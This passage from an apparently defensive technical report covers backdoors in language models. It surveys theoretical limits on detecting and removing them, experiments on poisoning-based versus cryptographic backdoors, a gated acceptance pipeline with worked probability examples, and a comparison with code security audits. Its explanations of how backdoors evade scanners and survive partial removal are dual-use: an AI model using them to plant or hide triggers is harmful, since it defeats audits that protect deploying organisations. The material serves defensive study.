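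The strategy fails when the class is too flexible for the size of the change. Suppose the class can give any combination of answers on 100 inputs and the attacker may change one answer. Every version of the function is then equally plausible, and you can't infer the remaining answer from the other 99.

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time, but if a class has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't always true, since at least one class, a somewhat artificial one, is easy to defend but hard to learn.

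Decision trees are a case where a defender can avoid learning. A tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives one in 2²⁰ of them. Suppose a tree has at most 100 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. For the change to be that small, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in the original tree or the altered one. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 0.01% of the time, so the defender can flag any input that goes that deep. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

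Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of functions that circuits of moderate size can compute, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker can change the function's output on one input so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because d·ε is tiny and the function's description contains evidence of the change. Efficient defenders fail because extracting that evidence takes too much computation.

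The proof also assumes that the defender sees only the finished function. The researchers point out that the trigger would be easy to find with the secret key used to build it. This is a theoretical reason to ask suppliers for records of how they made a model, and it adds to the experimental evidence that training data helps auditors.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present methods for removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes unseen germs and is harmless if there are none.

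The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (going back to zero after n − 1) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer. The user can do this without requesting x + y directly or knowing which inputs are faulty.

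For a machine-learning model, the researchers assume accuracy on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker may choose which inputs the model gets wrong. They also assume that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, which is harder to verify. Their definition of security requires the cleaned output to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

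The simplest case is a model that predicts a number when the correct answers are close to a linear function. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender draws a random line through x*, picks two other points on it, and extrapolates from the model's predictions at those points to x*. Suppose the two points are 6 and 8 units from x* on the same side, and the model predicts 20 and 26. The prediction rises by 3 per unit, so its value at x* should be 20 − 18 = 2. A backdoor that makes the model output 500 at x* doesn't affect this estimate, because the defender never runs the model on x*. The model may also be wrong at a few of the random points, so the defender repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates.

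Each of the two points, taken by itself, must look like a random draw from the whole set of inputs. Otherwise, the attacker could corrupt the region the defender tends to check. *Randomised smoothing*, a common defence against small changes to an input, has this weakness because it averages predictions close to x*, and an attacker can corrupt all of them.

Extending a line also magnifies errors. In the example, if the model predicts 20.1 and 25.9 instead, the estimate at x* becomes 2.7, so errors of 0.1 grow to 0.7. Under the theorem, errors can grow by a factor of up to 20n, where n is the number of input variables. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. If the noise in the correct answers isn't malicious, a more elaborate version reduces the growth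 to n^(9/10) and prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down. For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ.

A second method produces a complete clean model. It applies to functions whose inputs are each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The method requires every non-zero coefficient of the correct function to be reasonably large, so that an accurate model must contain all of that function's products, whatever else the attacker has done to it. The defender finds these products by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, then estimates their coefficients from trusted examples. The defender takes only the list of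 products from the suspect model, so the attacker has no influence on the final coefficients. For some classes of functions, including decision trees of limited depth, this is faster than any known way to learn the function from random examples.

These results do not yet apply to a model that writes code, because nobody has described the correct answers by a formula of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this structure is necessary. If the correct answers have no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting the same number of labelled examples, so the defender may as well train a new model. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work in practice. Practical attempts at removal in the TrojAI programme reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues report that defenders could not be certain a treated model was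 clean.

### Why the theorems and the experiments agree

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, yet scanners find 88% of the backdoored models in a test, because the theorems and the experiments consider different attackers. The theorems cover the worst attacker allowed by their assumptions, who may know the detector and design the backdoor around it. In the experiments, researchers planted backdoors by common methods, usually without trying to evade the detector being tested. A scanner can do well in such an experiment and still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

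How the backdoor enters the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers influences training only through the labels, meaning which examples the attacker pairs with the bad response. For the model to follow the rule on new inputs, it must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

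Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and models trained by the defender recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights and checked whether the sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Under this rule, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of the training examples, with 82–87% accuracy, but had not learned the rule.

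This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, but an auditor normally has no examples of the trigger before deployment. In another experiment, where the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present, Kaneko used a trigger-inversion method to find examples. These worked as well as examples labelled with the true rule when the trigger had one or two strings, but when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact response as its target, which a real auditor would not have.

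According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something besides labels, such as tampering with the randomness used in training or writing a cryptographic function directly into the weights. Draguns and colleagues did the latter in 2024 with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Some backdoors made by editing weights directly can be detected. AI agents flagged more than half of the models in which Zeng and colleagues had edited a few neurons. But a supplier who controls the weights can use a cryptographic construction, and a detector's success on poisoned models is little evidence that it would find one.

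How much a clean scan is worth therefore depends on who the likely attacker is. If an honest developer accidentally trained on poisoned web pages, the backdoor came through the data, as in most of the experiments. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions their impossibility proof requires, although they think a trained model could be hard to read in a less formal sense. The auditor doesn't have this reassurance if the supplier is the attacker.

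## An acceptance pipeline, with a worked example

No single check can clear a third-party model, so an organisation has to combine several and decide their order. It can arrange them as acceptance gates, each of which the model must pass before it moves closer to deployment. If the checks that take the least work come first, the more demanding ones only have to cover the models that remain. Two steps have a fixed place however much work they take. The file scan has to happen before anyone loads the model, because loading can run hidden code. The auditor also has to confirm the base model before analysing the weights, because subtracting the wrong base gives a meaningless difference.

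### Nine gates

| Gate | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Who decides | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and threat model | The planned use and the supplier's own threat model | A written brief, a list of unacceptable outcomes and a limit on the model's permissions | Product manager and security team | No download |
| 2. Quarantine | The files as delivered | An isolated copy and a hash of every file | Security team | A request for a new delivery |
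| 3. File scan | The quarantined files | Scan reports, and comparisons of the template and architecture with known good copies | Security team | Rejection, including when a scan doesn't finish |
| 4. Origin | Signatures, the supplier's records and the named base model | A verified signer and a confirmed base model | Security team | Questions to the supplier, then rejection if the answers don't hold up |
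| 5. Weight analysis | The weights of the fine-tune and its base, and the brief | A suspicion score and, ideally, a description of the change | Model auditor | A second detector and a longer trigger search |
| 6. Trigger search | The model, running in isolation | Candidate triggers or target outputs that anyone can try | Model auditor | Rejection if a trigger works |
| 7. Behavioural tests | The exact configuration planned for deployment | Failure rates with confidence bounds, and differences from the base model | Model auditor and product team | Correction by the supplier, a narrower use or rejection |
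| 8. Decision | All the evidence so far | A signed record of the accepted risk and the model's permissions | Product manager, with a veto for the security team | Rejection or one of the other responses to a flag |
| 9. Renewed audit | Any changed component | An updated record | The same people as at gate 8 | Return to the last approved version |

The first gate, writing the brief, takes almost no effort, but the later gates depend on it. In Bulut's experiment, the brief stated in a few sentences that the fine-tune should improve code for web requests and change nothing else, especially not the hosts that requests go to. A brief can also allow one change without allowing others. When Bulut's brief allowed requests to move to one new domain, the reviewer still flagged 42 of the 47 models that sent them to a different one.

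From gate 5 onward, the checks take much more computing time. A file scan takes seconds. Bulut's reviewer needed a median of 12 seconds to read a page of weight changes, but producing the page required about 50 clean reference fine-tunes. Bulut made and checked 1,520 fine-tunes in 38.5 hours on one workstation, so 50 would take a little over an hour. The model had 270 million parameters, and larger models would take far longer.

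### Comparison with official guidance

The US National Security Agency wrote its guidance on importing models with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from five countries. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) warns organisations not to run a new model straight away in their normal computing environment. They should first inspect it in a secure development zone, using approved scanners that look for malicious code. The guidance also tells them to:

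- get a threat model from the system's main developer
- confirm the origin and integrity of each file with signatures and hashes
- hire outside experts to audit the system when it is ready to deploy
- run a full evaluation before switching to a new version of the model
- keep the ability to return quickly to the last version that worked.

These recommendations fit the order of the gates, although they are not themselves a sequence. The NSA also wants the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity to be accountable for the AI system's security, which is a good reason to give the security team a veto at gate 8.

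In March 2026 the NSA co-signed newer supply-chain guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). It lists backdoors in models as a specific risk and recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new version before approval. Its quarantine instructions cover only outside data, which an organisation should keep on isolated systems until it has passed automated scans, but the same procedure suits models.

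Neither document describes weight analysis or a trigger search. An organisation that followed both could run a thorough file scan and a full set of performance tests and still accept ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding model. NCSC-NZ warns that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify and advises users to assess them before relying on them. An organisation could assess a tool by planting a harmless backdoor in a few of its own fine-tuned models and measuring how many the tool finds.

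Reese and colleagues add the two missing gates, because TrojAI studied both methods. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also call for several layers of defence, including checking provenance, filtering inputs while the model runs and monitoring continuously.

### Auditing the configuration that will run

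The audited model must be the one the organisation deploys. The match must cover more than the weights, because several other components also affect the output.

Quantisation rounds the weights, which slightly changes the score of every possible next token. If the right host name scores 10.02 and a wrong one 10.00, a rounding error of 0.03 can reverse their order, so a test of the full-precision model doesn't cover a 4-bit version. The chat template can contain a backdoor. The runtime, the software that runs the model, may split text into tokens differently, apply a different chat template or load another file from the same repository. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) showed that even weight files with identical hashes can behave differently on different hardware.

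This creates a conflict between the gates. Weight analysis works best on the full-precision files, because quantisation can hide traces of tampering, while behavioural tests need the quantised version. The organisation can resolve this by quantising the model itself. It takes the files that passed the first six gates, quantises them in quarantine and records the hash of the result. It then runs the behavioural tests on the quantised files with the intended template, runtime version, system prompt and hardware type. If the service will use two types of hardware, the organisation needs to run the tests on both.

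The audit record should list all these components, with a hash for each file and a version number for each program. The deployment software can then block any component that doesn't match the record. The NSA similarly advises organisations to store the hashes of every release in a tamper-proof place and to watch for unauthorised changes to the model's architecture and settings.

### A coding model from a contractor

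Suppose a company pays a contractor to fine-tune a base model it trusts to write better code for web requests. The contractor delivers full weights, which pass the first four gates. The company then runs Bulut's weight review, which in tests flagged 85% of the fine-tunes with the main backdoor and 2.2% of the clean ones.

What the result means depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. This example assumes that 1 in 1,000 such deliveries has one, though nobody has measured the real rate.

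Out of 100,000 delivered models, 100 would have a backdoor and 99,900 would be clean. The review would flag 85 of the backdoored models and about 2,198 of the clean ones, so a flagged model would have about a 4% chance (85/2,283) of having a backdoor. Of the roughly 97,700 models that pass, 15 would have a backdoor, or about 1.5 in 10,000.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

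odds after the result = odds before × P(result | backdoor) / P(result | clean).

The odds before the review are 1/999. A flag multiplies them by 0.85/0.022, or 39, and a pass multiplies them by 0.15/0.978, or 0.15. These multipliers stay the same whatever the starting odds. If the company thought 1 in 100 deliveries had a backdoor, a flag would raise the probability to 28% and a pass would lower it to 0.15%.

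The figure for a pass is optimistic because it holds only if any backdoor is of the type the review detects best. Bulut's reviewer caught none of the 12 models that changed one character of the host name, so for that attack a pass leaves the probability of a backdoor at about 1 in 1,000. If half of all backdoors were of a type the reviewer never catches, it would detect 42.5% of them, and a model that passed would have about a 6 in 10,000 chance of having a backdoor.

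### Adding a second detector

The company could also run Bulut's output comparison, which flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. If the two methods raise false alarms independently, a second flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 157 and raises the probability from 4% to 86%.

But the same kinds of clean model might trigger false alarms in both methods. In the worst case, the comparison wrongly flags only models that the weight review has also wrongly flagged. It would then flag 28% of those models (0.6/2.2), so a second flag would multiply the odds by only 3.5 and raise the probability to 12%. A single false alarm is too little data to determine where the probability falls between 12% and 86%.

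If the weight review flags a model but the comparison passes it, the probability falls back to between 0.10% and 0.14%, close to where it started. This result hardly depends on how much the false alarms overlap.

Two detectors that use the same evidence can share most of their errors. Bulut tested 960 clean models, including 640 whose training data legitimately contained the backdoor's new host names. The language model wrongly flagged 12 of the 960. A short script that read the same pages wrongly flagged 61, or 6.4%. If the script's errors had been independent of the language model's, it would have flagged about one of those 12, but it flagged eight. Once the language model has flagged a model, a flag from the script can therefore raise the probability of a backdoor from 4% to at most 5.5%, instead of the 34% that independence would imply.

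Running the same detector again adds even less. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, and the verdict was the same every time.

Reese and colleagues found similar problems when they combined detectors in TrojAI's first nine rounds. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs was 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some of this correlation is harmless, since two good detectors will agree when both are right, but they may also make the same mistakes. The researchers fitted two kinds of formula to combine the outputs. A combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five rounds on the separate holdout models. In another experiment, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors had less in common.

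The company must also decide what to do when the detectors disagree. If it rejects only models that both methods flag, it will catch 39 of Bulut's 47 backdoored models and reject at most 0.6% of clean ones. If it investigates every model that either method flags, it will catch all 47, but up to 2.8% of the clean models will also need investigation. CrowdStrike's two-stage method, which searches for a trigger only in the models that its first stage flags, is a version of the first policy. It makes sense for a hub with thousands of uploads, but the second stage never checks the backdoored models that the first stage misses. A company checking one important delivery can run both stages regardless of what the first one finds.

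### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Let p be the probability that the model has a backdoor, A the loss from accepting a backdoored model and R the cost of rejecting a clean one. Accepting is the cheaper choice on average if p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which means that

p < R / (R + A).

Suppose rejecting a clean model costs the company $20,000, mostly for a replacement and the delay. The table shows how the decision changes with the damage a backdoor could do. The probability of a backdoor is 0.1% without a test, 0.015% after a pass and 3.7% after a flag.

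| Loss from a backdoor | Highest acceptable probability | No test | Pass | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 9% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| $5 million | 0.4% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| $50 million | 0.04% | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| $500 million | 0.004% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The review is worth running only when its result could change the decision, as in the two middle rows. In the last row, even a pass isn't enough, so the company needs stronger evidence or a way to limit the damage.

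The table assumes the company must decide after one test. With $5 million at stake, it would do better to run the cheap output comparison on a flagged model. If the comparison passes the model, the probability drops to at most 0.14% and the company can accept. If the comparison flags it too, the probability is at least 12% and the company should reject. Neither decision depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap.

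A company with a lot to lose might also want to lower the score at which a detector raises a flag, which works if the detector's scores are spread out. But in Bulut's main test, no model scored between 21 and 59 on the reviewer's scale of 0 to 100, so a cut-off of 25 would have given the same results as the actual cut-off of 50. The company would have to look for other evidence.

### Choices after a flag

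Rejection is the simplest response, and often the cheapest when another supplier offers a similar model. In the contractor's case, the company has the trusted base model, so it can instead discard the delivered weights, inspect the training data and fine-tune the base itself. This removes anything the contractor planted directly in the weights, but a poisoned example that the company overlooks could plant the backdoor again.

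If the company investigates, it should start with what the detector found. Bulut's correct flags all included the attacker's domain, while most of the 12 false alarms were predictions that the model would put an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", into a web address. An engineer can judge such a finding much more easily than a bare score. The company should then ask the contractor for the training data, search it for the suspicious word and write test tasks that would reveal the change.

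The company should be careful about what it tells the contractor, because if the contractor is the attacker, a detailed report shows them what to hide next time. Repeated submissions are a risk even without a report. If each new version of a backdoored model has an independent 15% chance of escaping detection, a contractor who can submit ten versions has an 80% chance of getting at least one through. A corrected model should therefore face a stricter review than the first delivery.

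Limiting the model's permissions reduces the damage a backdoor can do. The NSA recommends running models in isolated containers or virtual machines behind a firewall that permits only listed connections. If the coding model's programs can connect only to approved hosts, an attempt to send billing data to a new address will fail and alert the company. In the table, reducing the possible loss from $5 million to $200,000 raises the highest acceptable probability from 0.4% to 9%, so the company could accept a model with one unexplained flag. These limits don't protect a customer who runs the code outside the environment the company controls, and they don't stop a backdoor that adds a security flaw without contacting a new host.

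If the trigger search finds a working trigger but the company has to keep using the model for a while, the company can filter inputs. Reese and colleagues tested simple classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict whether a backdoor is active. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.94. It was nearly perfect for backdoors whose output came directly after the trigger during training, and 0.87 for those whose output could appear anywhere later. Training such a classifier requires examples that contain the trigger, so it can't replace the search.

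### Attempting to remove the backdoor

Removal means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. The simplest methods delete suspicious neurons or train the model further on clean data. Selective Amnesia, which TrojAI researchers developed, retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its normal abilities and the backdoor. It then restores the normal abilities with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another TrojAI method, Tele-LoRA, generates an adapter that suppresses the backdoor in a language model.

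TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × (C_after / C_before),

where S is the attack's success rate and C is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a treatment cuts the success rate from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 92% to 90%. The fidelity is 0.90 × 0.98, or 0.88. This looks good, but an attacker who can send the trigger 30 times would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

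Trying to remove a backdoor can also damage a clean model. In one TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, deleting weights left the attack with a 24% success rate and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method that corrected the activations during use left the attack with a 7% success rate and clean models with 98% accuracy. But that method had been trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few companies could assemble such a set.

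Reese and colleagues warn that none of these methods can guarantee complete removal. TrojAI's staff could measure S because they knew the triggers, but a company that doesn't know the trigger in a flagged model can't calculate the fidelity of its own treatment.

A partly successful removal may make the backdoor harder to find. TrojAI's staff took four detectors that had scored perfectly in the language-model round and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case was close to random guessing. The effect was small in an earlier round on question-answering models, where weaker backdoors reduced ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05. But if a treatment turns a backdoor that always works into one that works occasionally, a clean scan is weaker evidence after the treatment than before it.

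NCSC-NZ lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce some poisoning risks before use, though they often reduce performance too. They are reasonable extra precautions for a model that has passed the gates. The company should treat a flagged model this way only as a last resort, when no replacement exists, and should combine the treatment with strict permissions. Treatment changes the model's weights, so the supplier's signature no longer covers it and it must go through the gates again.

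### When something changes

An approval applies only to the configuration in the audit record. A full audit after every small change would be wasteful, so the company can decide in advance which gates to repeat.

| Change | Gates to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights or a new adapter | All |
| New chat template | File scan, behavioural tests, decision |
| New quantisation, runtime or hardware | Behavioural tests, decision, plus a file scan if any files came from outside |
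| New permissions or a new use | Purpose and threat model, behavioural tests, decision |
| A better detector becomes available | Weight analysis or trigger search on the archived copy, decision |

The last row is a reason to archive both the delivered files and the base model. The comparison data need protection too. As NCSC-NZ points out, comparing a model with its past results is meaningless if someone has tampered with those results.

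The chances of accepting a backdoor and of raising a false alarm both grow with the number of updates. Suppose the contractor delivers a new version every month, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor. If all twelve versions in a year pass the weight review, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 0.18%, or 1 in 540. If all twelve are clean, the chance that the review flags at least one is 23%. The company therefore needs enough staff to investigate false alarms, and an approved earlier version to keep running in the meantime.

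## How a model audit compares with a code security audit

Several gates of the acceptance pipeline come from software security, where companies routinely pay outsiders to examine code. A code security audit is a time-limited search for flaws an attacker could exploit, usually by people who can read the source code. Model auditors can copy much of the procedure, but it produces weaker evidence about weights than about code.

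### How a code audit proceeds

Heuse's *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* describes a 16-week audit of OpenVPN, a widely used program for private network connections. Four researchers did the audit, which ended in March 2026.

The researchers began with the scope and a threat model. They worked with OpenVPN's developers to map the program's components and the points where data crosses from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They listed specific attacks, such as flooding a server with forged packets, and rated each for feasibility and severity. They used these ratings to decide which functions to read first.

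The code audit used three tools with custom rules for C to perform static analysis, which examines code without running it. Manual review produced most of the findings, including the worst one. An OpenVPN server should accept certain packets only if their session ID matches a value the server has computed. The comparison function returns 0 for a match, but the code treated every nonzero result as success. The server therefore accepted forged packets, which an attacker without a password could use to exhaust its resources.

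Dynamic testing means running the program. Its most automated form is fuzzing, in which software feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's fuzzing service had tested OpenVPN for years, but some of its test programs didn't compile and the rest covered only a small part of the code. The researchers wrote three new test programs for entry points that nobody had fuzzed. As a last check, they had an AI model review the code.

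The team auditing OpenVPN reported 18 findings: one critical, four medium, nine low and four informational. OpenVPN's developers fixed 14 during the audit, and the team checked the fixes. Sometimes this retest comes much later. The security company Quarkslab (2025) reported 81 issues in the code examples of PHP's documentation, then checked nine months later which ones the project had fixed.

NIST's minimum techniques for software developers, which followed a 2021 presidential order, include most of these steps. They also include historical test cases, which check that an old flaw hasn't returned.

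| Step for code | Counterpart for a model | How close is the likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Written brief and threat model | Close |
| Inventory of components | Bill of materials | Close, except for training data |
| Signature check | Signature check | The same |
| Static analysis | File scan and weight analysis | Close for files, weak for weights |
| Manual review | Reading templates, loading code and summaries of weight changes | Close for code, weak for weights |
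| Review of changes between versions | Comparison with the base model | Fairly close, if the auditor trusts the base |
| Dynamic testing and fuzzing | Behavioural tests and trigger searches | Similar methods, but no accepted measure of coverage |
| Rebuilding the program from source | Repeating the training | Weak |
| Findings with severity | Suspicious behaviours and the harm they could do | Close for severity, weak for the cause |
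| Fix | Retraining, removal or replacement | Weak |
| Retest | Repeating the gates | Close, but far more work |

### Where the likeness holds

The file scan is a small code audit. Pickle files, chat templates and custom Python loaders all contain instructions that a person can read, so the auditor can point to a malicious instruction and delete it.

Signatures work the same way whether the signed files contain code or weights. Inventories also serve the same purpose. When somebody discovers a flaw in a software library, a company with an inventory can look up which of its products include that library. With a bill of materials for its models, it can look up which ones were trained on a poisoned dataset or built on a backdoored base model, provided the supplier filled in the entries honestly.

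Code and model auditors can both save work by concentrating on what changed between versions. Bulut's weight review is the closest model counterpart to a code diff. On the page for one backdoored model, row 41 of 80 showed the swap of "test" for "invalid", while most other rows listed punctuation and programming symbols that ordinary fine-tuning also affects.

A comparison of two versions of source code lists every changed line, and the list is short when the change is small. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in a model slightly, so the reviewer has to rely on a summary of the changes, which can miss a backdoor.

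### Where it fails

The OpenVPN researchers could call the inverted condition an error because they knew what the function was supposed to do. No document lists the right answer to every prompt a language model might receive. A brief can rule out a few behaviours, such as sending requests to a new host, but the auditor has to think of them first. Few programs have a complete specification either, but a reviewer can often infer what the programmer intended from the names and comments in the source code.

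A code finding usually comes with a file and line number, so another engineer can check it in minutes, whereas a weight-analysis finding may be only a score or a pattern spread over many matrices. Code reviewers can also reject code that is too obscure to read, but an organisation can't apply that rule to weights because it would rule out every language model.

Code testers can measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. If a program contains a rule such as "if the request mentions the autumn migration plan, use the other host", and no test mentions the plan, the coverage report will show that the second half of the rule never ran. The tester can then find the backdoor by checking the code that didn't run, though the report doesn't identify it as a backdoor. In most language models, an ordinary prompt uses nearly all the weights, so a similar count would be close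 to 100% after a single test, with or without a backdoor. Tanveer mentions the spread of a model's activations as one possible coverage measure for a related kind of search, but didn't test it. Even full coverage wouldn't prove that code is correct, because a test could run OpenVPN's faulty line many times without trying a forged packet.

Software can also have a reproducible build, which means anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Outsiders can then confirm that a published program came from the published source. Repeating a model's training rarely gives the same weights, because training involves random choices and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

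Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice with the same settings and data but different random seeds. The two models' next-token predictions differed by an average KL divergence of 0.057 (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is 0 if they are identical). A backdoored version of another model, Phi-2, differed from the original by only 0.000015 on eight ordinary prompts, almost 4,000 times less. The ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models. But if honest retraining varies this much, an auditor who repeats a supplier's training and gets slightly different predictions can't tell whether the difference is just random or the supplier added a backdoor.

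Software cannot always be rebuilt exactly either. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects would still compile.

The last difference is that flaws in code are usually easier to repair. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises audits of free software, lists 231 findings with security impact. Developers fixed all 16 of critical or high severity, all 34 of medium severity, and 80% of the rest. A backdoor in a model's weights usually can't be fixed by a change as small as correcting one line of code, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Any retraining can also alter the model's other answers, so the auditor has to repeat tests that the model had already passed.

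Some software flaws are also hard to fix with a small change. PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, had a flaw in how it handled running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the developers considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, making new attacks possible or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. They released a fix in October 2026. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a month later they patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete fix from October.

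### How much code audits find

Measured results don't support the idea that a code audit settles whether a program is secure. Tang and colleagues ran three static analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025. Half the snapshots contained a known vulnerability, and the other half were versions in which the developers had just fixed one. A snapshot counted as flagged if the tool raised any relevant alert in the files that the fix changed.

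| Analyser | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

If the tools were reacting to the known vulnerabilities, they would flag the vulnerable versions more often than the fixed ones. Only the 2024 release of Infer clearly did. The newest CodeQL flags about three times as many vulnerable versions as the 2021 release, but also about three times as many fixed ones.

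CodeQL probably found fewer than 20.7% of the known flaws, because an alert about something else in the same file also counted. In one case, a 2021 CodeQL alert was in a different file from the one the developers repaired. When Tang and colleagues inspected the largest drops in performance within projects, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings included a line that the repair changed. These were extreme cases, so the shares may be higher elsewhere.

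The alerts may still be useful despite these results. An alert on a fixed version may point to a different, real flaw. Known vulnerabilities are also the ones that escaped earlier checks, and developers who use such a tool every day may have fixed others before anyone recorded them.

*QLCoder* (2025) reports a similar figure from a separate test, in which CodeQL found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. The paper's own system, which writes a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability, succeeded in 53% of the cases it tried. Much of the difficulty is therefore in knowing what to look for, as with backdoors.

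Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 static analysers from the research literature. Most focus on a few well-known kinds of flaw, and their developers tested them on small collections they had made themselves. Hermann and colleagues also note that fuzzing can miss a vulnerability that needs a specific input. Behavioural tests of a model can miss a trigger for the same reason.

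These rates can't be compared directly with those of model scanners, because researchers tested most of those scanners on a few kinds of planted backdoor but tested the static analysers on thousands of different flaws that nobody had planted for a test. Like scanners of pickle files, static analysers can report success after an incomplete scan. Semgrep did so on every run, although 79% of the cases had parsing errors or timeouts, so a code auditor who read only the final status would miss these failures.

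Human reviewers find flaws that tools miss, but they don't find everything. OpenVPN's inverted condition had been in the code since May 2022. A 2023 audit by another company, which may not have covered that line, reported mostly minor issues.

PHP had an audit too, in 2024, when Quarkslab spent almost two months on its source code. OSTIF, which organised the work, lists 17 findings with security impact, two of them of high severity. While fixing one of them, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw. The audit hadn't established how serious the flaw was, and nobody had a working attack at the time. The developers couldn't agree on a repair, and the work repeatedly stalled. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to run code on a server through the same flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

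### Planted faults in code

Most code audits look mainly for honest mistakes. A planted fault is harder to find because its maker has tried to hide it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that when it processed Unix's login command, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler processed its own source code.

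Thompson then only had to compile this version once, install it and delete both alterations from the source. The installed compiler would still put the backdoor into every compiler and login command it built from the clean source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who has to run code they can't trust.

A fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from its base model, much as a program can inherit one from its compiler. This can happen even if the fine-tune's maker publishes clean training data and code. David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure for compilers. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an independent second compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect compiler. This method depends on exact rebuilds, so it has no direct counterpart for models.

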